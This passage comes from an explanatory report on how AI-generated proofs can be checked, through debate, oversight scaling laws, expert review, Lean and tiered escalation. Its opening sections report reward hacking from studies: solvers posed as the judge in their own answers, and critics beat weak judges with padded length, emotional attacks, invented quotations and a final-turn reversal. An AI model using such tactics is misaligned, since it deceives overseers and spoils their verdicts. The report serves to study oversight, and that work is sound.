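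Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used a harder and more realistic test. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, in the following way:

1. The model writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The same model, now acting as critic, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and gives eight separate verdicts on whether the final answer is correct.
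4. The solver's reward is the share of verdicts in its favor, and the critic's reward is the rest.

The judge stayed frozen, meaning that training never changed it. For comparison, the researchers trained one model without a critic and another with the answer key as its judge. The best accuracy on new problems was 72.63% without a critic, 74.74% with one, and 77.30% with the answer key. The share of the performance gap that debate recovered is therefore

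$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}\approx 45\%$$

This percentage sounds more impressive than the two-point gain behind it. More importantly, training with a critic kept the solver's accuracy close to its peak for much longer. Without a critic, accuracy fell after the peak while the solver's reward kept rising. This matters because someone without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

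The solver that trained without a critic learned to win by adding comments to its solutions in which it pretended to be the judge or a critic. It did this in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all cases by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. The researchers did not see this behavior when a critic trained alongside the solver.

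### Critics that learn to hack the judge

The critic can also hack the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge favored length. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, but they also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think that training with debate will produce a critic that hacks the judge unless the rules restrict it.

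Even with a limit, the critic stopped reviewing solutions impartially. It often conceded that a solution was correct early in training but rarely did so by the end, although its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. The reward for objecting had overridden those instructions. The mathematician should therefore give less weight to an objection from a critic trained to win than to one from a critic that was free to agree.

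Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) saw a more extreme version in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They trained a Qwen3-30B model as both proposer and critic on competition mathematics, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. Proposal accuracy rose throughout training and ended between that of a model trained with consultancy and that of one trained with the answer key.

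The judge's verdicts got worse at the same time. In the version where both sides speak twice, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions after the first 50 training steps. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It also learned to call the solution correct in its first critique and then attack it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge's verdicts worsened in the same way, but more slowly.

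Answers can improve while verdicts get worse, because the judge may still accept good solutions slightly more often than bad ones even if it rejects most of both. That may be acceptable to a developer who only wants a better solver, but it would be useless to the mathematician, who needs a verdict on one particular proof.

The published results of Wells and colleagues come from a single training run per method, and they spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for consultancy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues suggest that these results conflict with their own, more favorable ones because the Qwen model could already solve most of the easier problems that Wells and colleagues used. The lack of a word limit is another likely reason, since the Gemini critic also overwhelmed its judge without one.

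### Whether more rounds help

Neither Kenton, Siegel and colleagues nor Elasky and colleagues found that extra rounds of argument helped, but they may help when systems optimize against the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic then began to bluff, for example by inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable, and accuracy nearly matched that of the standard judge with a single critique. The reply made no difference with the standard judge.

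*Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion without training. The researchers had models write several arguments and kept the ones that did best with the judge, which imitates some of the pressure of training. More rounds made the judge harder to hack where hacking occurred. But selecting the critic's arguments as well as the proposer's was not measurably better than using a fixed critic.

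Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, on the other hand, found that fixed critics did no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic has to train together with the solver. Selection and training may differ too much to compare. Selection can only choose among things a model already tends to write, while training can produce behavior that the model almost never showed before. A fixed critic may therefore work with selection but fail with training.

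Another experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues suggests that a system can detect a false lemma and still be unable to convince a weaker judge. They trained a critic using the answer key. It learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones quite well when they rewarded it for reaching the right verdict itself, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict.

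### As the gap widens

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used a judge that was not much weaker than the model it judged. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, while the solver that trained with a critic reached about 75% at best. A human judging far more capable systems would be at a much greater disadvantage.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how much such a disadvantage matters. They borrowed the Elo rating from chess. If the overseer has rating J in a game and its opponent has rating D, the overseer wins with probability

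$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(D-J)/400}}$$

so equal players each win half the time, and a player 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues let models of different strength play four oversight games, including debate, and related each model's rating in the game to its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers.

On most of the question sets tested, stronger models were better judges of debates, but stronger debaters were no better at defeating the judge. This is encouraging, because a more capable debater arguing the false side faces an equally capable one arguing the true side. But in a game where one model hid malicious code and another looked for it, greater ability helped the attacker more than the defender.

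From these trends they projected how well a trusted model could oversee one that is 400 points stronger in general rating. The oversight can happen in steps, with the trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and three steps with a 90% success rate each have a combined success rate of only 73%. With the best number of steps, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games. All four rates fall further as the overseen system becomes stronger.

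Debate's lead is smaller than it looks. Engels and colleagues modeled their debates on those of Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, in which each question has two possible answers, so a judge guessing at random would succeed half the time. The 51.7% also comes from lines fitted to models not trained to win debates. If training makes debaters better at exploiting the judge, the line for debaters may not stay flat.

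### Looking for the crux together

If a weak judge can't decide between two strong advocates, the advocates could try to settle as much as possible themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, took this idea from human mediation. Two models with different answers read each other's arguments and look for the particular premise or step that makes them disagree. Each then updates its confidence and either keeps its answer or adopts the other one. They stop when they agree or after five turns. A weaker model then reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

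The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two models had disagreed without being told to and exactly one was right. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, both small and now old. They were right 62.1% of the time after disagreement resolution and 49.2% of the time after an ordinary debate, in which each model had to defend its first answer to the end. These figures are averages over both judges, both pairs of models and three question sets.

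| Judge's accuracy | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who never interact | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better of the two models, without a judge | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Exactly one of the two answers was always right, so choosing at random would have been right half the time. Debate did no better than chance. Disagreement resolution beat chance, but always following the better model in each pair would have been more accurate on average. A user could have identified that model without knowing the answers to these questions, because the same model in each pair was ahead on all three question sets. Disagreement resolution beat the better model only for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, by about three points.

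The judge had almost no influence on the outcome. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The 62.1% therefore measures how often the models agreed on the right answer after discussion, and is little evidence of whether a weak judge can check them. In more than a third of cases, they agreed on the wrong answer. On the hardest questions, the judges were right about 38% of the time after GPT-4o and Claude had conferred, compared with about 57% when the two models had argued separately.

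GPT-4o was especially easy to sway, changing its answer in 86% of its turns. The models' stated confidence also did little to show when they were wrong. Jiang and colleagues treated "high" confidence as a probability of 75%, which gives a Brier score of about 0.06 if the model is right and 0.56 if it is wrong. GLM-4.6 averaged about 0.07 when it was right and 0.54 when it was wrong, so it must have reported high confidence nearly every time.

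The advantage over debate also disappeared with stronger judges, which did about three points better when the models kept arguing. This makes sense because a capable judge can learn something from the models' disagreement that it would miss if they agreed. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method also relies on both models honestly looking for the truth.

The mathematician can ask the systems to find the crux of their disagreement without accepting the consensus. She could have one of the approving systems and one of the dissenters write down the exact claim on which they differ, and keep their original verdicts on record even if they later agree. A specialist who would need weeks to check the whole proof might be able to settle that one claim in an afternoon.

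## Expert adjudication in practice: proofs, peer review, answer keys and medicine

A specialist who rules on a disputed claim may get it wrong, and a second specialist may disagree. An expert's ruling is still usually the best evidence available, and most of the answer keys in the earlier experiments rest on such rulings. How much to trust a ruling depends on what the expert saw, whether they knew which answers came from an AI system, and how often another expert would have ruled the same way.

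### Graders of proofs

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* compared three inexpensive AI judges with human experts on 1,000 attempted proofs of Olympiad problems. The experts had scored each proof from 0 to 7, and a score of 6 or more counted as a pass. The AI judges were given a reference solution. When a pass required approval from all three judges, the panel disagreed with the human grader on 121 proofs, passing 45 that the human had failed and failing 76 that the human had passed.

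To see who was right, the study gave 40 of these disputes to GPT-5.5, a stronger model, without showing it the human grade or the judges' scores. It agreed with the human in 22 cases and with the panel in 18. The sample contained too many proofs that the panel had passed. After reweighting to match all 121 disputes, GPT-5.5 agreed with the human in about 52% of cases.

GPT-5.5's explanations suggest why. It typically accepted the broad argument and then based its verdict on one technical question, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it. Even a more capable judge can't settle that question until somebody chooses a standard. The grading scale caused some of the other disputes. The AI judges could award only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, while the human gave 4 or 5 points to 32 of the 45 proofs that only the AI judges passed. On those 32 proofs, the AI judges and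 the human may have largely agreed about the mathematics.

Each proof came with one expert grade, so the comparison can't show how often two human graders would have disagreed. It also provides little evidence about new theorems, which have no reference solution. The study cites other work in which inexpensive judges without a reference solution were about 10% less accurate than the strongest models.

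First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, comes closer to the mathematician's case. Leading experts set ten research problems from their own fields, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. According to The Sociable, the organizers tried systems such as GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deepthink and got a confident proof of every problem, but experts found that only two of the ten proofs were correct. An internal OpenAI model did better. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after feedback from experts, the company considered at least five of the model's attempts likely correct, but the experts rejected one attempt that OpenAI had been confident about.

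### Reviewers of scientific papers

Peer review offers better evidence on how often experts disagree. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists worked in the same subfields as the papers. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers, and the rest came from three AI systems that had read the same manuscripts and could raise up to five points each.

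The raters could probably tell which criticisms came from AI systems, because those followed a fixed format that supported each claim with quotations. After rating the individual criticisms, they had to say which AI reviewers matched the best human one, so by then they certainly knew which reviewers were AI systems.

| Reviewer | Criticisms rated correct | Criticisms rated correct, significant and well supported |
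|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The scientists who rated the criticisms also chose the best and worst human reviewers, which probably widens the gap between those two rows. The limit of five points probably helps the AI systems in the last column, since they had to leave out their minor objections. The first column matters most for the disputed proof, because about one AI criticism in six was incorrect. The mathematician should therefore have someone examine the dissenters' objection before she believes it. According to Kim, Yoon and colleagues, most of the incorrect criticisms arose because the AI systems had a weak grasp of a subfield's methods, lost track of long papers and their supplements, or exaggerated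 minor faults.

The AI reviewers also made the same points as one another more often than human reviewers did. Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared each criticism from one reviewer with each from another and estimated how many of these pairs made the same point. The share was 21% for two AI reviewers, 5% for an AI reviewer and a human, and 3% for two humans.

Part of this gap comes from the length of the reviewers' lists. Human reviewers made about nine points each, and AI reviewers about four. If two lists of four points have two in common, 2 of the 16 possible pairs match, or 12.5%. If two lists of nine have two in common, only 2 of 81 match, or 2.5%. Even so, the averages imply nearly four matching pairs between two AI lists and only two or three between two of the longer human lists.

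In the same study, one AI reviewer raised about 27% of a given human reviewer's points, close to the roughly 26% that a second human raised. If several AI systems raise the same objection to a lemma, the repetition adds less evidence than it seems to, while a human reviewer is likely to notice something different.

A second scientist rated 908 of the criticisms to measure how consistent the ratings were. The two scientists agreed 86% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but only 60% of the time on how significant it was.

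Much of the 86% agreement could be due to chance, because both scientists rated most criticisms as correct. The study's agreement statistics imply that two people who gave the same mix of ratings at random would have agreed about 80% of the time. If both scientists rejected equally many criticisms, then when one called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only a little more than a third of the time. Kim, Yoon and colleagues prefer a different statistic, which shows almost perfect agreement on correctness, because the usual one can look misleadingly low when nearly all ratings fall in one category. But someone deciding whether to dismiss an objection needs to know how reliable the rare "incorrect" ratings are, and the scientists disagreed on those.

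Experts disagree even more when they have to give an overall verdict. Kim, Yoon and colleagues describe an experiment that NeurIPS, a large AI conference, ran in 2014 and 2021. Two committees independently reviewed about 10% of the submissions, and each time one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The committees were judging merit as well as correctness, so two specialists would probably disagree much less about whether a particular lemma is false.

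### When the answer key is wrong

Answer keys contain these disagreements too. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) re-examined the keys for two collections of news summaries, SummEval and QAGS-C. The keys record whether each summary contains a hallucination, defined here as a statement that the original article does not support.

Three experts rated each summary. SummEval counts a summary as free of hallucinations only if all three gave it full marks for consistency with the article, while QAGS-C requires at least two of the three to approve each sentence. These answer keys therefore also depend on votes and on a chosen threshold.

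Atasoy and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash look for hallucinations in the same summaries. Two members of the team then re-judged cases in which the key and the two models did not all agree, covering all 41 in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval. Their published percentages imply that they overturned the original label in 22 of the 41 cases and 78 of the 100. In QAGS-C, this changed 9% of all labels and raised Gemini's measured accuracy from 87.7% to 96.2%.

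The procedure probably exaggerates this large correction. The adjudicators saw the original label and both models' written reasons. A reason that points to an exact phrase helps a reader find a real error, but it can also lead the reader to mistake a harmless phrase for an error. The adjudicators had no particular experience with hallucinations and used their own definitions of the term. They judged separately and agreed with each other in 88% of the QAGS-C cases and 83% of the SummEval cases.

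The two adjudicators discussed the remaining cases, and if they still disagreed, they took a majority of five labels: their own two, the original one and those of the two models. The models could therefore help correct the key later used to score them. Atasoy and colleagues left every label unchanged if both models agreed with it, so any error that the original experts shared with both models remains in the key. A fairer test would give the adjudicators two conflicting labels with a reason for each, without revealing which came from the key, and would include some labels that nobody had disputed.

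Even if only half of the changes in QAGS-C were right, more than 4% of its original labels would have been wrong. Many of the differences between voting and debate in the benchmark experiments were smaller than that. Random errors in an answer key affect both procedures about equally. But when the key misses subtle faults, it lowers the score more for a procedure that is especially good at finding them, because its correct findings are marked as mistakes.

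### Third readers in medicine

Doctors often settle disagreements by asking for another opinion. In many European breast screening programs, two radiologists read every mammogram, and if they disagree, a third radiologist or a panel decides. The third radiologist may see the first two opinions along with the images, and may then lean towards one opinion.

This kind of arbitration is cheap because most scans never need it, but it can't correct an error that both readers make. Suppose a program screens 20,000 women, of whom 100 have cancer. Each reader finds 80% of the cancers and wrongly flags 4% of the healthy women, and the error correlation between the readers is 0.5 in both groups. These numbers are invented, but they show how accuracy and workload are connected:

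| | Women with cancer | Healthy women |
|---|---|---|
| Both readers flag the scan | 72 | 414 |
| The readers disagree | 16 | 764 |
| Neither reader flags the scan | 12 | 18,722 |

The third reader sees 780 scans, about 4% of the total. Even if the third reader never makes a mistake, the three readers together can find at most 88 cancers, because the first two both miss the other 12 and don't refer them. If the first two readers' errors were independent, they would both miss only four.

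If an AI system of the same accuracy replaced the second radiologist, and its errors correlated with the first reader's to the same degree, the program would find as many cancers as before and the number of human readings would fall from 40,780 to 20,780. If the correlation were 0.75 instead, the radiologist and the AI system would both miss the same 16 cancers. The third reader would also have fewer disagreements to settle, so the program would look more efficient while finding fewer cancers.

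A screening program can discover such a change, though often after a delay. Biopsies show which of the flagged women have cancer, and some of the missed cancers cause symptoms before the next screening. The mathematician may never get that kind of feedback on a theorem unless someone finds a counterexample.

### What a proof checker settles

In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can adjudicate without relying on anyone's opinion, because a small core program checks every step of the formal proof. Confident wording and length don't affect the result, so most tricks that work on human and AI judges fail here.

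A person still has to check what the formal statement means. For example, the faulty step in the worked example of debate inferred b = c from ab = ac and a ≥ 0. An AI system translating this into Lean may change the condition to a > 0, because the step fails when a is 0. Lean will accept the new version, because it is true. But the original step is still wrong, and the mathematician can't rely on the new version if the theorem needs the case a = 0. Contradictory conditions are worse, because any conclusion follows from them and Lean will accept it.

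In September 2026, OpenAI published a claimed solution, with a Lean proof, to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI said it took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written paper.

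Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can still rely on the Lean version, provided it states the theorem correctly, but it is no basis for reusing a lemma from the paper, because Lean may never have checked that lemma.

The mathematician could use Lean for the disputed lemma alone. She or a colleague would write the formal statement, or at least check it line by line, before any of the seven systems starts work. The five that approved the proof would then try to prove the lemma, and the two dissenters would try to prove that it is false. If either side succeeds, that settles the dispute over the statement, however many systems voted the other way. If neither does, she has learned little, because a true lemma can be very hard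 to formalize when it relies on results that nobody has put into Lean. She would still have to confirm that the rest of the proof uses the lemma exactly as formally stated.

### More proofs than specialists can read

Formal proofs have become more important because AI systems now produce proofs faster than specialists can check them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that most results took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

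OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the company also revised fourteen others and that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization.

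Accounts differ on who found the errors. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The Infobae article, published on 29 November, still gave the October figures of three withdrawals and about 42%.

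The three withdrawals out of 722 count only the errors that somebody has found and judged fatal, so they don't give an error rate. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician quoted by Infobae, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the proofs that Lean has not checked, which are the majority.

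If each of the 372 groups has one main result, about 216 of these results lack a formal proof. At three hours each, producing them took the equivalent of about 27 days of ChatGPT Pro. If checking each one took a specialist two weeks, one person would need more than eight years to check them all. The work would have to be spread over many people, because nobody specializes in all of these subjects. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven of them relevant, and that only one had a formal verification.

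Poor writing slows the checking. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems and found it unintelligible. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and its reply described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". One AI system's rejection of another's claimed proof does not settle whether the proof is correct, but it may be a reason to send that manuscript to a specialist early.

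All of these readers knew the manuscripts came from OpenAI, and the company's name probably got them more attention. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University, whom Infobae also quotes, called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. A referee who doesn't know the source is less likely to trust a proof because of a company's reputation, but may also reject a correct proof because it is badly written.

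When specialists concentrate on one result, they can check it thoroughly. In May 2026, OpenAI's model solved a geometry problem that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, and the company sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* says that nine researchers signed the resulting 19-page companion paper.

OpenAI returned to that approach for two of the three major results it announced on 26 October. One is a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI rivendica tre scoperte scientifiche, c'è anche Kakeya* reports that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped to propose the hypothesis in 1999, are examining the proof with Ryan Williams of MIT. They asked OpenAI to publish the text and the Lean proof immediately so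 that others could check them too. The other result is a 1,147-page proof about the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics. According to Hindustan Times, five physicists are keeping it private until they are convinced it is correct. This keeps other researchers from relying on a proof that may be wrong, but it also means they can't help check it.

The three computer scientists have also written an open letter to ask how the field should credit people for checking, correcting and explaining proofs as well as discovering them. A specialist who spends months confirming a machine's theorem may currently get little credit for it, so the answer could affect how many are willing to do the work.

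## Tests of mixed procedures: when to accept, debate or escalate

Specialists can check only a small part of what AI systems now produce, so it makes sense to save their time for doubtful cases. Most mixed procedures first apply an inexpensive method, such as a vote or a single judge, to every case. If the voters agree, or the judge is confident enough, the verdict is final. Otherwise the case goes to a debate, a stronger AI judge or a human.

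Under such a plan, a 5–2 split over a proof leads to a further check, while a 7–0 verdict does not. The plan works only if disagreement and low confidence are good signs that an answer is wrong.

### Coverage and precision

Coverage is the share of all cases that the cheap procedure settles, and precision, as before, is the share of those that it gets right. A stricter rule for accepting answers usually raises precision and lowers coverage. If the next stage is right with probability h on the cases it receives, the whole procedure has an accuracy of

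$$\text{coverage}\times\text{precision}+(1-\text{coverage})\times h$$

One example is Theoria (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026), a system that checks an AI model's answers. It rewrites the model's reasoning as a series of small steps and states a justification for each, which can be a citation, a calculation or a fact given in the problem. AI judges then check whether each justification covers everything that changed in its step, so a hidden assumption should show up as an unexplained change. Theoria accepts an answer only if every step passes.

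The test used 185 very difficult questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics. Theoria accepted 105 answers. For comparison, Claude Opus and a model based on GPT-5.5 each rated the answers as a whole, and Saldivar and Slivinski counted each model's 105 highest-rated answers as accepted. Combining the three checkers gave these results:

| Rule for accepting an answer | Accepted | Correct | Coverage | Precision | Left for a specialist |
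|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three checkers accept | 67 | 65 | 36% | 97.0% | 118 |
| At least two accept | 109 | 102 | 59% | 93.6% | 76 |
| At least one accepts | 140 | 125 | 76% | 89.3% | 45 |
| No checking | 185 | 155 | 100% | 83.8% | 0 |

Requiring two approvals instead of three adds 42 answers, of which five are wrong. Requiring only one adds another 31, of which eight are wrong. The added answers are therefore much less reliable than accepted answers are on average.

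The best rule depends on how accurate the specialist is. If she is always right, requiring all three approvals gives an overall accuracy of 98.9%, and requiring two gives 96.2%. If she is right on 90% of the cases she receives, the figures are 92.5% and 92.1%, so the stricter rule adds 42 reviews but raises accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

Saldivar and Slivinski calculated these combinations afterwards from existing verdicts, and the samples are small. The 95% confidence interval for precision runs from about 90% to 99% for the strictest rule and from about 87% to 97% for two approvals.

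The combination probably works because the checkers use different methods. Theoria and Claude Opus each accepted eight of the 30 wrong answers, but only two were the same, about as many as expected by chance. In a separate test of 95 proofs, each with one planted error, GPT-5.5 caught 90 errors when it judged step by step and 79 when it judged each proof as a whole. Most of the difference came from hidden assumptions, where it caught 29 of 32 errors step by step and 20 when judging the whole proof. For the mathematician, changing how a system checks the proof may therefore be more useful than adding a system from another company.

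### Nine conflicts with the answer key

Nine of Theoria's 105 accepted answers disagreed with the answer key. Saldivar and Slivinski had four AI judges compare the two answers each time, once without labels and once with labels showing which answer came from the key. A verdict required agreement from at least three judges. The judges consistently favored Theoria in two cases and the key in one, and the other six remained ambiguous.

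If the two clear cases count as correct, Theoria's precision rises from 91.4% to 93.3%. Saldivar and Slivinski also report a "favorable" precision of 100%, but that counts all nine answers as correct, including one that all four judges rejected once they saw the labels. In another case, three judges preferred Theoria's answer when they didn't know its source, but only one did when they knew which answer was official.

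Both wrong answers that got past all three checkers were among the six ambiguous cases, so they may not be errors. However, the four judges came from the same GPT and Claude families as the checkers and may have found the same mistakes plausible. A human expert would have been a better judge.

### A second human only after a disagreement

When organizations want a human involved, they usually show that person the AI's recommendation and let them accept or reject it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared this arrangement with a "hybrid confirmation tree":

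1. A human judges the case without seeing the AI's answer.
2. An AI system judges the same case independently.
3. If they agree, their answer is final.
4. If they differ, a second human, who has not seen the AI's answer either, decides.

When there are two possible answers, the result is the same as a majority vote among two humans and one AI system, but the second human only has to look at the disputed cases.

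Berger and colleagues used recorded judgments from ten datasets, in which 1,229 people had decided, for example, whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. For each case, they worked out what the tree would have decided with every possible pair of people. In all ten datasets, the tree was more accurate than people who saw the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases.

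The tree did better because people tend to stick with their first answer. When the AI disagreed with someone and was right, which happened in 21% of cases, that person adopted its answer only 34% of the time, whereas an independent second human sided with the AI 71% of the time. The tree gained about eight points from these cases. When the AI disagreed and was wrong, which happened in 13% of cases, people kept their correct answer 80% of the time, but the second human rejected the AI's error only 47% of the time, so the tree lost about four points.

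The tree depends on the AI being right more often than not. On cases the AI got wrong, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate than people with AI advice. It was also less accurate than people given AI advice with explanations in 3 of 16 comparisons. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task on which people without help were right 51% of the time, so the second human was breaking ties almost at random.

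Human weakness matters even more if the alternative is to trust the AI alone. If each human is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, the tree is right with probability

$$p^2+2p(1-p)\,a$$

For the hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87% of the time, this gives about 70%. The tree beats the AI alone only if two humans who agree are more credible than the AI, which means that

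$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2>\frac{a}{1-a}$$

If the AI is right 95% of the time, each human must be right more than 81% of the time. Expert-level systems may well exceed that threshold on examination questions. Nobody knows how accurate the AI or the humans would be on a new theorem.

The choice of the second human also makes a large difference. In the five datasets where Berger and colleagues could measure individual skill, the tree beat AI advice by 5.6 to 17 points when the second human was from the top third, depending on how skilled the first human was. When the second human was from the bottom third, the tree did 1 to 3.3 points worse. They suggest reserving the best experts for the role of second human.

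The people in these recordings didn't know they were breaking a tie. A real tiebreaker would know the case was disputed and might examine it more carefully, so the tree still needs a live trial.

### Confidence instead of disagreement

Detecting disagreement requires at least two judges per case. Using one judge's confidence instead is cheaper. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *JEV-as-a-Judge* with JEV, a commercial service that returns a verdict and a probability but no explanation. JEV costs less than half a percent as much as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for the same judgments.

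The task was to decide which of two answers was better. If JEV's probability for its verdict was at least 90%, the verdict was final. Otherwise GPT-6 judged the pair without seeing JEV's verdict. Li and colleagues chose the 90% threshold on 96 pairs with known labels and then applied it unchanged to 1,610 others.

| | Sent to GPT-6 | JEV alone | JEV, then GPT-6 if unsure | GPT-6 alone | Share of GPT-6's fee |
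|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 1,340 pairs | 25% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 27% |
| JudgeBench, 270 harder pairs | 65% | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 67% |
| All 1,610 pairs | 31.5% | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 41% |

The combined procedure can beat GPT-6 because the two judges make some different mistakes. However, the overall result mostly reflects the easier RewardBench pairs. JudgeBench is closer to the disputed proof because it tests knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and JEV was unsure about two-thirds of the JudgeBench pairs. In a later live test on 570 pairs from two new collections, the procedure was exactly as accurate as GPT-6, but it sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the fee.

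Low confidence can flag verdicts a judge is unsure about, but not those where something has misled it. Among verdicts JEV gave with at least 90% confidence, 1.5% were wrong when the better answer was the more elaborately written one, and 7.9% were wrong when the worse answer was. When JEV had to judge whether free-form answers contained invented claims, without a source to compare them with, it was right 53.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 91%. The other AI judges in that test were right at most 56% of the time.

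A threshold that works on one kind of question can fail on another. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge, the same selection method gave a threshold of 70%, and the procedure then lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench. Only 32 of the 96 pairs used to choose the threshold came from that benchmark. Li and colleagues recommend testing on about 100 labeled cases from one's own work and choosing a threshold that looks safe even on a pessimistic estimate. The mathematician could do this with old proofs, but she would have to assume that the new proof is similar to them.

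### Settling prediction markets

A procedure can also combine agreement with confidence. In a prediction market, people bet on future events, and someone later has to rule on whether each event happened. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, had three models rule on 1,189 questions from the exchange Kalshi. All three read the same search results. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and a third that the paper calls GPT-5 Nano in some places and GPT-4o in others.

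| | Average confidence above the median | Average confidence below the median |
|---|---|---|
| All three models agree | 97.9% correct (563 questions) | 75.4% correct (415 questions) |
| Two against one | 56.5% correct (46 questions) | 58.2% correct (165 questions) |

A majority vote on every question was right 82.9% of the time. Accepting only unanimous answers settled 82% of the questions with a precision of 88.3%. Accepting only answers that were both unanimous and confident raised precision to 97.9% but settled just 47% of the questions. When the models disagreed, their confidence added almost no information. The cutoff for a confident answer was the median confidence on these same questions, so the rule still needs testing on new ones.

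Kota also let the models read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. Accuracy fell by almost seven points to 76.1%, but most of that loss must have arisen before the discussion. Over all the questions, the models changed 45 answers from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a difference far too small to explain the drop. Even on questions where the models agreed before any discussion, accuracy was only 80.2%, compared with 88.3% for unanimous answers in the voting run. These counts don't support the paper's explanation that confidently wrong models talked others out of correct answers, so the experiment is weak evidence against debate.

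### When to hold a debate

Debate may be worth its cost on some questions even if it doesn't help on average. The difficulty is to pick those questions in advance. Hu and colleagues, whose comparison of voting and debate gave mixed results, also tested whether the opening votes could help. On MuSiQue, the test that requires combining facts from several passages, Llama 3.1 8B produced these results:

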